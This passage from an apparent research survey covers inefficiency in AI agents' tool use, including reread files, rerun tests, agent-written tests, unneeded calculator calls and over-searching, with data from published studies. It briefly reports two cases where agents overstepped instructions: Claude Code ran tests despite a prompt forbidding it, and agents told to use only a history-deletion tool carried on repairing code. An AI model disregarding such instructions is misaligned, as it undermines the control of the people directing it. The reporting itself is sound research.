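| MCP-Atlas | First turn | 111 | 47.5% | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| MCP-Atlas | Second turn | 163 | 40.8% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | Third turn | 281 | 32.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% |

The fall after the first turn on MCP-Atlas is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, which would happen about once in 250 times if removal had no effect. A call on the first turn has almost nothing to duplicate, so the removed material must have been mainly restatement and padding. Some of it probably helped the agent plan.

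A second test measured whether removing the marked waste from earlier reasoning changed the agent's next action. The researchers generated 16 continuations with the waste and 16 without it, then compared the actions. The actions changed detectably at 3.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5% on MCP-Atlas. Removing all earlier reasoning changed them at 25.0% and 37.9% of turns. At the researchers' threshold, about 5% of turns would show a change by chance, so the 3.0% on SWE-bench Verified is no higher than expected from noise.

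In the third test, a judge removed restatement and padding from the reasoning while the agent worked. On SWE-bench Verified, this deleted 41% of the reasoning, and the solve rate was 89.5%, compared with 89.0% without deletion. On MCP-Atlas, it deleted 46%, and the rate was 62.3%, compared with 65.0%. Deleting all the reasoning reduced the rates to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on MCP-Atlas.

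These tests provide much more evidence about reasoning text than about tool calls. The second and third removed only reasoning. The first could also remove duplicate calls, but the published results combine those deletions with deletions of text, so many harmless text deletions could hide a harmful effect of removing calls. None of the tests removed detours, the largest category. Most of the 18% figure therefore rests on the judge's opinion, and the study provides little direct evidence that agents could have skipped the marked calls.

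The comparisons between settings also depend on the judge, but they help suggest possible causes. Waste varied more between benchmarks than between models and was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents have to find out which tools are useful. Models with less waste were not consistently less successful. For all six models, failed runs had a higher share of waste in visible text and tool calls than successful runs did. In Kimi K3's reasoning, successful runs had the higher share. With more reasoning, models generally took fewer detours but restated more, and the overall share of waste did not steadily rise or fall.

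Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi K3 with the same reasoning setting in several scaffolds. Three of these started the command line in the wrong Python environment on SWE-bench Verified, which caused failed imports and repeated attempts. One listed a timeout value that its own software rejected, so the model had to make the call again. The scaffolds caused these extra calls, so training isn't needed to explain them. Kimi K3 also wrote out from memory what it took to be the project's original fix and later abandoned it, about equally often in every scaffold. It almost never did this on MCP-Atlas, so the habit seems to depend on the model and the type of task. Imitation could have caused it, but the study did not vary the training records.

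The judge can also miss waste that is obvious from outside the run. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents kept trying to install packages and reach unavailable sites. The agents produced much more output, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge rated many of the attempts as reasonable individually.

### Running the agent without the call

The most direct way to check whether a call was needed is to run the agent again with that call unavailable. For searches, this shows which questions the model can answer unaided. *To Run or Not to Run* uses the same method to study whether coding agents need to run tests, with three agents and 200 real software issues. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In the other, the agents were instructed not to run tests or project scripts, and the software needed to run them was missing.

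| Agent | Issues | Solved with execution | Solved without | Change in tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SWE-bench Lite | 64% | 63% | −56% |
| Claude Code | SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 64% | −62% |
| Codex | SWE-bench Lite | 73% | 74% | −14% |
| Codex | SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 73% | −1% |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Lite | 6% | 7% | −26% |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 14% | 13% | −68% |

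Each row covers 100 issues. Across all 600 pairs of runs, the agents solved 29 issues only with execution and 24 only without it. Claude Code sometimes disobeyed the prompt and got a usable test result about 0.4 times per issue, compared with about five times when unrestricted, so the researchers repeated its SWE-bench Verified runs with the test commands blocked in the scaffold. With the commands blocked, Claude Code solved 63 issues instead of 67 and took 54% less time.

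None of these differences in success is statistically significant, but the test runs may still have been useful. Only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. The average may also combine useful runs with harmful ones. On SWE-bench Verified bugs whose reference fix changes a single place in the code, Claude Code solved 79.0% with execution and 72.6% without. On bugs that require changes in four or more places, it solved 23.1% with execution and 46.2% without, but there were only 13 such bugs.

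Barring a tool measures the combined effect of all its uses, and it may also change how the agent works. An agent that can't run tests may read the code more carefully. To isolate one call, a researcher would have to block it at one point in a run and continue many times from there. Suppose the success rate is around 65% and the call raises it by three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researcher would need about 4,000 continuations with the call and 4,000 without.

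### Checks that find nothing

Even a perfect replay can undervalue a check that passes. *TACO* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools, scores a call by comparing the answers before and after it. The score is positive if the call corrects a wrong answer, negative if it spoils a right one, and zero if it changes nothing, so a check that confirms a correct answer always gets zero.

*DetourBench* acknowledges a related limitation. The search program that computes the minimum is given the right record in advance, even when several records are similar. An agent may have to open two or three to find the right one, so its extra steps may be reasonable. In another of the paper's experiments, removing one sentence that named the right source made agents read 2.9 more irrelevant legal provisions per run. Whether a read is superfluous can therefore depend on whether the agent was given that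 sentence.

A fair test uses the odds at the time of the call. A check pays when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that it catches an error the agent can then correct, $L$ is the loss this avoids and $c$ is the cost of the check. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) derives a rule of this kind and traces the reasoning to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information.

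Suppose a patch has a 10% chance of being wrong, the tests detect half of such faults, and the agent can repair 60% of the faults detected. Then $p$ is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 3%. If a wrong patch costs $20 to fix later, running the tests is worth 60 cents. If a run costs 5 cents, the agent should run them, even though they will find nothing in 95 of 100 cases. If they pass and the agent runs them again on the same code, $p$ is practically zero for a reliable test, and the second run is worth less than a cent.

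Agents do run checks that fail this rule. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) had seven models decide whether to test a partner before relying on its work. In one case, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models ran it anyway. Skipping the test was best in 32 of the 74 scenarios and testing was best in the other 42, so a general instruction to check less would also have caused losses.

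A confirming result can be valuable in itself if the agent would otherwise hold back. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an agent that must decide whether to act on a stored fact that may be out of date. If it would refuse to act without a check, but would act after a confirmation, the check pays when

$$c < \pi(\kappa - \theta p^+)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a confirmation, $\kappa$ is the cost of not acting, $\theta$ is the harm from acting on a false fact, and $p^+$ is the probability that the fact is false even after a confirmation. If not acting costs $10, the chance of a confirmation is 80%, and the expected harm from acting after a confirmation is $1, the check is worth up to $7.20. The check is worth nothing if no possible result would change the agent's decision.

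The loss is usually the hardest number to find, so *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calculates how large it would have to be for a verifier to break even. The same approach works for the Claude Code results on SWE-bench Verified. With execution, the agent used about 80,000 more input tokens and 24,000 more output tokens per issue, and solved three more issues in 100. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the extra cost equals that of 200,000 input tokens per issue, or about 6.7 million per additional solved issue. At $3 per million input tokens, execution pays for itself if solving another issue is worth more than $20. This figure is rough, since the gain of three issues could be due to chance.

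The probability of catching an error is also easy to overestimate. On the issues that Claude Code failed to solve in either condition, 80 runs included a test after the first edit. In 65 of those runs, the agent's own tests passed at least once even though the final patch was wrong.

### The price of one reread

A model keeps no memory of a run between steps, so the scaffold normally resends the whole history at each one. An early tool result therefore adds input tokens, and so cost, to every later step. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) reports on a study of coding agents in which the high cost came from input tokens rather than output.

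Most large providers reduce this expense with prefix caching. They store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text. If a result contains $n$ tokens and the scaffold sends it in $k$ later model calls, its cost in full-price input tokens is

$$n\,[1 + r(k-1)]$$

where $r$ is the cached price as a fraction of the full price. Suppose an agent rereads a 3,000-token file at step 10 of a 50-step run. The result goes into 40 later calls, the first at full price and the other 39 at a tenth of it:

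$$3{,}000 + 39 \times 300 = 14{,}700$$

The reread costs nearly five times its own length, and without caching it would cost 120,000 tokens. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues report that cached prices range from 0.05 to 0.5 of the full price across providers, which puts the cost between 8,850 and 61,500 tokens. The same reread at step 48 would cost only 3,300 tokens because it would go into just two later calls.

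If the reread takes its own turn, it also adds a model call that resends the existing history. With 40,000 tokens of history in the cache, that adds the equivalent of 4,000 input tokens. Writing the tool call might take another 100 output tokens, equivalent to 500 input tokens, which brings the total to about 19,200. Zeng and colleagues measure waste in output tokens, so they would count only the 100 tokens of the call, which can greatly understate the cost of repeated reads.

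Deleting a tool call's result later may not recover the money. Any change to the history breaks the match with the provider's cached text, so the provider charges full price for everything after the change. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested 42 combinations of agent and deletion method in which the agent kept its last two turns intact. Estimated costs fell in 26 of them when all input had the same price, but in none when the estimate included caching.

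Unneeded results may also make the agent worse at its task. In *To Run or Not to Run*, OpenCode used a small model with a context window of about 65,000 tokens. On issues it failed to solve both with and without execution, it edited a correct file 54.1% of the time without execution and 32.6% with it. The researchers suggest that test output crowded out the source code. If so, counting only the tokens used by a needless call understates the harm of making that call with such a model.

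## Rereading files and rerunning tests in coding agents

Repeated work is easier to measure in coding agents than in most other agents because their trajectories include the text of every file they read and show when they made each edit. Hu and colleagues at Purdue University, whose Django example appeared earlier, searched 1,200 coding trajectories for three kinds of repetition and estimated what each cost. The agents attempted 300 issues from SWE-bench Verified, once in each of four configurations. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its main model and a cheaper model for its helper agents. The other three ran Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus in Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model does everything through shell commands.

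### What counts as repeated work

Hu and colleagues first labelled every step by its purpose, such as reading code, changing the patch or running a test. Pattern-matching rules labelled about 93% of the steps, and GPT-5.1 labelled the rest. The researchers then looked for three behaviours:

- **Subsumed retrieval:** a search or file read that returns only code that an earlier search or read had already returned, ignoring differences in whitespace.
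- **Similar script generation:** a new script that largely repeats an earlier one, whether the agent saves it as another file or types it straight into a command.
- **Test re-execution:** every run of the same test between two changes to the patch, except the last.

The test rule ignores differences in how the agent starts a test or filters its output. Running a test once after each edit never counts as a repeat.

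| Configuration | Issues solved | Average cost per issue | Issues with any repeat | Cost of repeated retrieval | Cost of similar scripts | Cost of repeated tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 76.67% | $0.520 | 79.00% | 5.01% | 1.02% | 0.83% | 6.86% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.33% | $0.554 | 97.33% | 8.42% | 9.57% | 3.17% | 21.16% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | 72.67% | $0.365 | 98.00% | 7.88% | 8.85% | 5.39% | 22.12% |
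| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 65.67% | $0.102 | 96.67% | 11.41% | 7.91% | 3.43% | 22.75% |

The cost of a repeated step includes the model's reasoning and command, the tool's output, and resending all of this with later model calls. With Sonnet 4.6, the repeats cost roughly 4 cents per issue in Claude Code and 12 cents in Mini-SWE-Agent. Small differences between the three Mini-SWE-Agent rows mean little, because the number of flagged steps typically varied by about 16% when Hu and colleagues repeated runs on other issues.

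These estimates leave out later steps caused by a repeat, such as another round of reasoning about the same failed test, so the full cost may be higher. In a follow-up experiment with remedies for these behaviours, total cost generally fell by more than the cost attributed to the repeats. But the estimates also include repeats that the agent needed, as in one Django issue.

### One Django issue in two scaffolds

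Django issue 13158 concerns `none()`, a method that should make a database query return nothing but failed to do so when the query combined several others. In Claude Code's run on this issue, repeated retrieval took 6.96% of the cost, similar scripts 7.10% and repeated tests 3.19%:

$$6.96\% + 7.10\% + 3.19\% = 17.25\%$$

The repeated retrieval includes the code that the main agent read after its helper, which it may well have needed.

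The similar scripts were four attempts to reproduce the bug, each 23 to 29 lines long and typed into a command. Each one configured Django, prepared a test database, created some data, built the queries and checked the result. The agent changed only a few lines at a time. It corrected the database set-up after an error about a missing table, then corrected the test environment, then replaced a counting method that Django doesn't allow on combined queries, and then removed a default sort order that caused another error. Several of these runs gave the agent information it needed for the next attempt, so they look more like detours than superfluous calls. But the agent wasted effort by writing out the same set-up four times when it could have saved the script and edited it.

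The repeated tests include the eight failed attempts described earlier, all with Django's general test command. The agent then looked through the test directory, found that Django's own repository uses a separate program to run its tests, and passed all 31 tests with it. The detection rule keeps the last run and flags all the earlier failures, including the first, which was informative. Someone who knew the right command could have avoided them all, but the agent did not know it at the start. The 17.25% is therefore more than the agent could have saved with the knowledge it had.

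Qwen-3.5 Plus worked on the same issue in Mini-SWE-Agent. At step 40 it tried to edit a function with `sed -i`, a shell command that replaces text in a file. The edit failed without an error message. At step 41 the agent read the function again, saw that nothing had changed, and made the edit with a Python script. The rule flagged the read at step 41 because it returned the same code as a read at step 29, but the agent needed that read to find out that the edit had failed.

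This is a general weakness of comparing returned text. After a successful edit, a reread normally returns at least one new line, so the rule doesn't flag it. After a failed edit, the reread returns the old text, so the rule flags it. The rule could therefore mostly miss a wasteful habit of rereading every file after every edit, even when the edit tool has just displayed the result.

### Why agents read the same code again

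Hu and colleagues attribute repeated reading partly to silent edit tools and partly to agents reading a whole file and then returning to parts of it. On an issue in the astronomy library Astropy, Qwen-3.5 Plus printed all 2,243 lines of a file at step 2, then read passages of 74, 79 and 47 lines from it at steps 3, 10 and 11. The agent had little time to lose track of the file between steps 2 and 3. Either the full read or the shorter ones may have been unnecessary.

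Some rereads come long after the first read. On an issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, MiniMax-M3 read 51 lines of a file at step 22 and 13 of those lines again at step 194. Just before the second read, it had run one test six times while repeatedly reversing its diagnosis. It may have reread the code to reorient itself. Hu and colleagues' instructions for agents allow a reread when the text is too far back in the context to rely on.

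In Claude Code, 50.15% of repeated retrievals involved one agent retrieving something another agent had already retrieved, usually because a helper's summary left out the exact code. Using helpers still saves money because they run on a cheaper model and keep long search results out of the main agent's context.

An agent can read more lines than another and still reread a smaller share of them. Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent retrieved an average of 573 lines per issue, of which 16.69% were repeats. Claude Code retrieved 1,032 lines, of which 11.05% were repeats.

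Other researchers also find frequent rereading, though they define it differently. In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted requests for a range of lines that the agent had already seen and that had not changed since. Over all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, Mini-SWE-Agent made 1,875 such requests with GPT-5 mini and 5,840 with MiniMax M2.5. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, made 5,097 with MiniMax M2.5. Each total is about one reread for every five model calls, so the higher totals with MiniMax M2.5 come mainly from longer runs.

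*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 37.0% of 2,500 runs by Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the agent read the same file at least three times within ten actions without writing to it. This measure doesn't check which lines the agent read, so reading three separate parts of a long file would count.

The pattern was more common in failed runs (44.7%) than in successful ones (34.0%), but it also became more common as issues got harder, from 25.5% on easy issues to 51.6% on hard ones. Difficulty may therefore explain much of the link with failure. The link was weaker on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. These results give little reason to think that rereading itself makes agents fail.

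Repeated text is also common with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. *TraceLite* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 41.75% of the model's tool results in Mini-SWE-Agent shared text with another result from the same run. This is weak evidence of waste because a single matching line counts as shared text, and the median overlap between results was only 5.9%. In one Django run, though, the agent displayed all its changes at step 3 and again at step 5, with no edit in between. The second display was part of a command that also tried to run the tests, so leaving it out would have saved the repeated output but not a turn.

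### Why agents run tests again

Claude Code repeated a test on 49.67% of issues, the lowest share, and MiniMax-M3 did so on 83.00%, the highest. MiniMax-M3 repeated tests at least six times on 107 issues, and at least ten times on 50 of those. Claude Code repeated tests at least ten times on only 8 issues.

Hu and colleagues identify three causes. The first is an unfamiliar test runner, as in the Django example, where the agent kept retrying a command that couldn't work.

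A second cause is that the result doesn't contain the information the agent needs. On an issue in the algebra library SymPy, MiniMax-M3 ran one test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently to find out why the test raised two exceptions. None of the filtered results contained a clear error. The agent then set its patch aside, ran the test on the original code, and discovered the problem came from the Python version. It could have saved the complete output once and searched it, but it did need more information than its first filtered result contained.

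The third cause is indecision. On another Django issue, Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent applied a patch at step 66 that made one test fail. That test required the old behaviour that the issue asked to remove, so the agent should have updated the test. It recognised this option but could not decide whether its instructions allowed it. Without changing the patch again, it ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times until it ran out of steps and failed the task. The test result was clear from the start, so these repeats are much better examples of unnecessary calls than the SymPy ones.

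The timing of repeats suggests that such stalls are not the usual cause. Depending on the configuration, between 48% and 73% of repeated runs came directly after the previous run of the same test, which fits an agent that is trying another command or looking for missing output. Repeats ten or more steps apart, which fit a stall better, made up 1.76% of the total in Claude Code and 18.78% with MiniMax-M3. Timing can't show the cause of any one repeat, since a stuck agent may also run a test twice in a row.

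GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* gives more direct evidence that incomplete output causes repeated calls. It describes a trial of a utility that shortens command output before the agent reads it. When the utility removed text the agent needed, the agent sometimes opened the original output or ran the command again. Individual results were shorter, but tasks took longer and used more tokens on average. GitHub's scaffold also used to notify the agent that a background task had finished but omit the result, so the agent needed another turn to fetch it. In both cases, the extra call was a reasonable response to the way the tool returned its result.

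Rerunning a test on unchanged code can be deliberate. Wang and colleagues built a system that blocks some repeated file reads and gives the agent a reference to the earlier result instead. The system still runs repeated tests but adds a warning, because the agent may have had a reason to repeat them.

Coding agents do not all end their runs with the same test. Shu and colleagues found no recognised validation command after the last change to the source code and within the final five actions in 61.8% of the runs they examined. The share was slightly higher in successful runs (63.2%) than in failed ones (58.2%). Some agents may have tested earlier or used a script that the rule didn't recognise.

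### Test files that agents write themselves

Some agents write new tests for almost every issue, while others almost never do. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. All the runs used Mini-SWE-Agent, whose standard prompt suggests testing.

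GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them for 62.0% and had the highest solve rate of the three, at 74.2%. An agent can therefore solve most issues while rarely writing test files, but these results are weak evidence that the files are useless, because the models differ in many other ways.

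Comparing runs by the same model removes some of these differences. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for 97.5% of the issues it solved and 97.8% of those it didn't. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner wrote them for 92.3% of the issues it solved and 82.5% of those it didn't. The tests may have helped DeepSeek solve issues, or it may have been more likely to write them on easier issues, as with the useless rerun in the earlier 1,000-run example.

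Agents often used their test files to see what the program did, much as they might read its source code, as well as to check the final patch. In all five models that wrote test files regularly, the files contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which fail if a condition is false. On solved issues, Kimi K2 Thinking's test files contained an average of 19 print statements and 3 assertions.

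Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt, asking two models to write at least one new test file per issue and telling two others not to write any. They also removed the standard suggestion to test from the second pair's prompt. Each model attempted the same 500 issues as before.

| Model | New instruction | Issues on which it changed as instructed | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Input tokens | Output tokens |
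|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to +1.4) | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to +1.2) | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to +2.2) | −32.9% | −14.0% |

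None of the changes in solved issues is statistically significant, but the changes in token use are significant for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. The evidence that writing test files uses more tokens is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps agents solve issues.

Chen and colleagues caution that these results don't establish equal effectiveness. The interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of 6.4 percentage points, or 32 issues in 500, which would matter to most users. If the observed loss of 13 issues is real and came from the missing test files, Kimi had been using about 12.6 million input tokens for each additional issue it solved. Whether that was wasteful depends on the price of the tokens and the value of a solved issue.

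The total can also stay the same while individual results change. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2's result changed on 54 issues, half from failed to solved and half from solved to failed. Many such changes probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. Kimi K2 Thinking's result changed only slightly more often on the 340 issues where it stopped writing test files (73 issues, or 21%) than on the 148 where it wrote them under both prompts (24 issues, or 16%).

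Some of DeepSeek's test files may have been useful. On the 373 issues where it stopped writing them, it failed 49 that it had previously solved and solved 28 that it had previously failed. Part of that net loss could be chance, because its original success rate on these issues was 63%, above its overall rate of 60%, and would probably have fallen somewhat on a second attempt anyway.

The experiment is also limited because each model had only one run per issue and prompt, and some of the original and new runs used different versions of the scaffold or different routes to the model. Because the agents could still run the repository's existing tests and make short checks on the command line, the results apply only to new test files and don't show whether an agent could safely stop testing altogether.

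### Scaffold, model or training records

The two main studies suggest different causes for different behaviours. In Hu and colleagues' results, the scaffold seems to matter more than the model. Repeats made up 21% to 23% of the cost for three models from three developers in Mini-SWE-Agent, while for Sonnet 4.6 they made up 21% there and 7% in Claude Code.

The details fit this explanation. Claude Code has an edit tool that gives detailed feedback, and its system prompt includes an instruction not to create files unless absolutely necessary. Its agents created 0.21 draft files per issue, compared with 2.72 to 7.07 in Mini-SWE-Agent, where models often wrote a new script for each code change. Hu and colleagues found no instruction in Claude Code against rerunning tests on an unchanged patch, and its agents repeated tests 2.09 times per issue, about as often as Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6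 (2.51) or Qwen-3.5 Plus (2.10).

This comparison doesn't rule out training as a cause. Claude Code differs from Mini-SWE-Agent in many ways, and Sonnet 4.6 may have had more training in one scaffold than in the other. The three models in Mini-SWE-Agent may also have learned similar habits from similar records.

Models differ much more in how often they write test files. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking worked in the same scaffold with the same suggestion to test, yet one wrote test files for 2.4% of issues and the other for 97.6%. Most of that gap must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training. Training includes both imitation and rewards, though, and either could produce a habit of writing tests.

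Neither study traces the behaviour to training data. Hu and colleagues mention training only as a future use of their work, which they say could help developers produce more efficient trajectories. Chen and colleagues changed the prompt but not the models.

In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for deleting useless text from their own history and told them to use only that tool when asked. The agents often carried on with the repair instead. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised a standard repair procedure during training, but they did not test this. A history full of repair steps could also have led the agents to continue, since language models tend to repeat earlier actions in their context even without training on recorded runs.

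## Searches and calculations the model did not need

Researchers can see in a recorded run when a coding agent rereads a file. But to find out whether a model already knew a fact it looked up, or could have done a sum it sent to a calculator, they have to ask it the same question without the tool.

### Tool calls on questions the model can answer

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define tool overuse as relying on tools for questions that the model could have answered from its own knowledge. Let $Q$ be the set of all questions and $P$ the questions that the model answers correctly without tools, so that its unaided accuracy is $\alpha = |P|/|Q|$. If the model calls at least one tool on a fraction $\beta$ of the questions in $P$ when tools are available, the tool overuse rate is

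$$\mathcal{O} = \alpha \cdot \beta$$

The overuse rate was measured for two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on harder problems adapted from MATH, a competition set. Dividing each rate by the model's unaided accuracy gives $\beta$.

| Model | Problems | Unaided accuracy ($\alpha$) | Overuse rate ($\mathcal{O}$) | Share of solvable problems with a call ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
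| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.3% | 66.2% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 50.6% | 30.3% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 53.0% | 35.6% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 17.3% | 12.5% | 72% |

The overuse rate can't exceed $\alpha$, so a weak model can have a low rate even if it often calls tools it doesn't need. On MATH, Mistral's rate is about a third of Llama's, yet Mistral calls tools on a slightly larger share of the problems it can solve without them. That share, $\beta$, is better for comparing models.

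On GSM8K, Llama averaged 2.53 calls per problem when it had tools, and its accuracy rose only from 82.3% to 83.2%. But a correct answer without tools doesn't prove that a call was unnecessary. A model that solves a problem six times in ten without tools may well get it right in a single test run, even though a calculator would have improved its chances.

Qian and colleagues also gave 50 GSM8K problems that need no tools to two complete agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent used its file system 35 times, ran Python 7 times and consulted the user twice. It sometimes saved results to files for no reason, which doubt about arithmetic can't explain. AgentGPT used its code tool 16 times, in one example after it had already produced the answer. Both systems took about ten times as long as the GPT model alone.

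### Easy problems with and without a calculator

Newer models also make unnecessary tool calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt each GSM8K problem eight times without tools. They classed a problem as easy for a model if it solved the problem in at least half of its attempts, and as hard otherwise. Each model then attempted the problems again with an optional Python interpreter.

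| Group | Calls per easy problem | Accuracy on easy problems, without and with tools | Calls per hard problem | Accuracy on hard problems, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 0.53 | 93.2% → 86.4% | 0.58 | 16.4% → 46.0% |
| Four models trained to use tools by reinforcement learning | 1.42 | 93.2% → 89.9% | 1.57 | 18.3% → 29.1% |
| Six open models | 0.86 | 95.8% → 81.3% | 0.93 | 14.1% → 15.6% |

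Averaged across the three groups, models called the interpreter 0.93 times per easy problem, almost as often as on hard ones. The number of calls therefore hardly depended on whether the model needed help.

A few models distort two of the group averages. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, ReTool-32B made 3.09 calls per easy problem. Without it, that group would average 0.87, about the same as the open models. Two small Llama models account for most of the fall in accuracy among the open models. They lost 28 and 49 percentage points, while the four Qwen models lost between 1 and 5.

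Only two models did better on easy problems when they had tools. SimpleTIR-7B's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 96.9%, and its training had filtered out runs with turns that achieved nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.8%, but only 360 of the 1,319 problems counted as easy for it. Its accuracy without tools over the whole set works out to about 36%, which is so low for a model of its generation that something other than arithmetic errors, such as the format of its answers, probably lowered the score.

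Selection could explain part of the drop in accuracy on easy problems. If the same attempts without tools were used both to identify the easy problems and to calculate the score without tools, some problems counted as easy through luck, and accuracy on them would drop in any second round. Combining the easy and hard problems, weighted by the number in each group, removes this effect. Accuracy was still lower with tools for 14 of the 16 models.

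The longer prompt or the required format probably contributed to the drop in accuracy, along with the calls themselves. GLM-4.6 made 0.09 calls per easy problem, so it used the interpreter on at most 9% of them, yet its accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. If the calls caused the whole drop, more than half of them must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. The results on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, also suggest that the calls were not the only cause. On the problems that counted as easy for GPT-5.2, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3% once it had a Python interpreter.

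Models also call tools that can't help. On a standard test in which every available tool is irrelevant to the request, the leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%. Zeng and colleagues attribute overuse to models misjudging their own knowledge and to rewards that don't depend on the number of calls.

### Searching for the wrong things

A search can add misleading text as well as information, so its effect is less predictable than a calculator's. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects from real chat logs. Each model answered once without searching, once with a required search and once when free to choose whether to search.

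GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it never searched and 0.86 when it always searched. When it chose for itself, it searched for 32% of the subjects and scored 0.85. If it had known both results and made the best choice for each subject, it would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but mostly for the wrong subjects. The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is somewhat exaggerated, because choosing with knowledge of the results also counts answers that were right by luck.

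A needless search can make an answer worse. Requiring the open model GPT-OSS-120B to search worsened 32% of its answers on the 150 subjects it already described very accurately, but improved 44% on the other 350. When the model could choose, it searched for only 30% of the subjects, though searching for 61% would have been best, so an instruction to search less would probably have lowered its score.

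### More searches, no more correct answers

Once an agent has started searching, it also has to know when to stop. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measure the cost of going on too long in tokens per correct response. They add up the cost of all responses, including the wrong ones, and divide by the number of correct ones:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\sum_q \text{correct}_q}$$

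For each question $q$, the model writes $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ tokens and runs $s_q$ searches. The weights reflect typical prices, with one search costing as much as 500 written tokens.

The test has 1,188 questions, about half of which have no answer. Some of these unanswerable questions ask about the future, some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary information. The correct response is to decline to answer or ask for clarification.

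In one experiment, they varied the number of searches that the model o4-mini could make.

| Searches allowed | Correct responses, averaged over both kinds of question | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.8% | 7,666 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first three searches. Further searches almost doubled the tokens used per correct response without improving overall accuracy. The total stayed flat because accuracy on answerable questions kept rising until about seven searches while correct refusals fell, from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with up to 19. o4-mini also used more tokens per correct response here than in the study's main comparison, where it could make up to ten searches and used only about 1,020, so it probably searched far more in this experiment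 than it normally would.

The best number of searches depends on the question. *AutoSearch* (2026) made one model perform a fixed number of searches and found that a single search was nearly enough for simple factual questions. Questions that combine several facts needed up to three, and further searches lowered accuracy.

Across nine models in the main comparison, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and doubled the number of tokens used per correct response, from 382 to 765. On unanswerable questions, the published average for correct refusals fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average drop among the other eight was 2.5 percentage points, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

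Xie and colleagues found that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Models declined to answer in roughly nine out of ten cases when all the evidence indicated this, but in fewer than one in five when all of it supported some answer. An agent that keeps searching therefore collects more material that seems to support an answer.

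Earlier turns of a conversation can also affect how often a model declines. GPT-4o-mini declined less often after a series of answerable questions than after a series of unanswerable ones, although the final question was the same.

Agents also search more when the results are poor. When the researchers replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the cost per correct response became 3.6 times as high. Many of the extra searches were probably retries, which are reasonable when an agent has found nothing useful.

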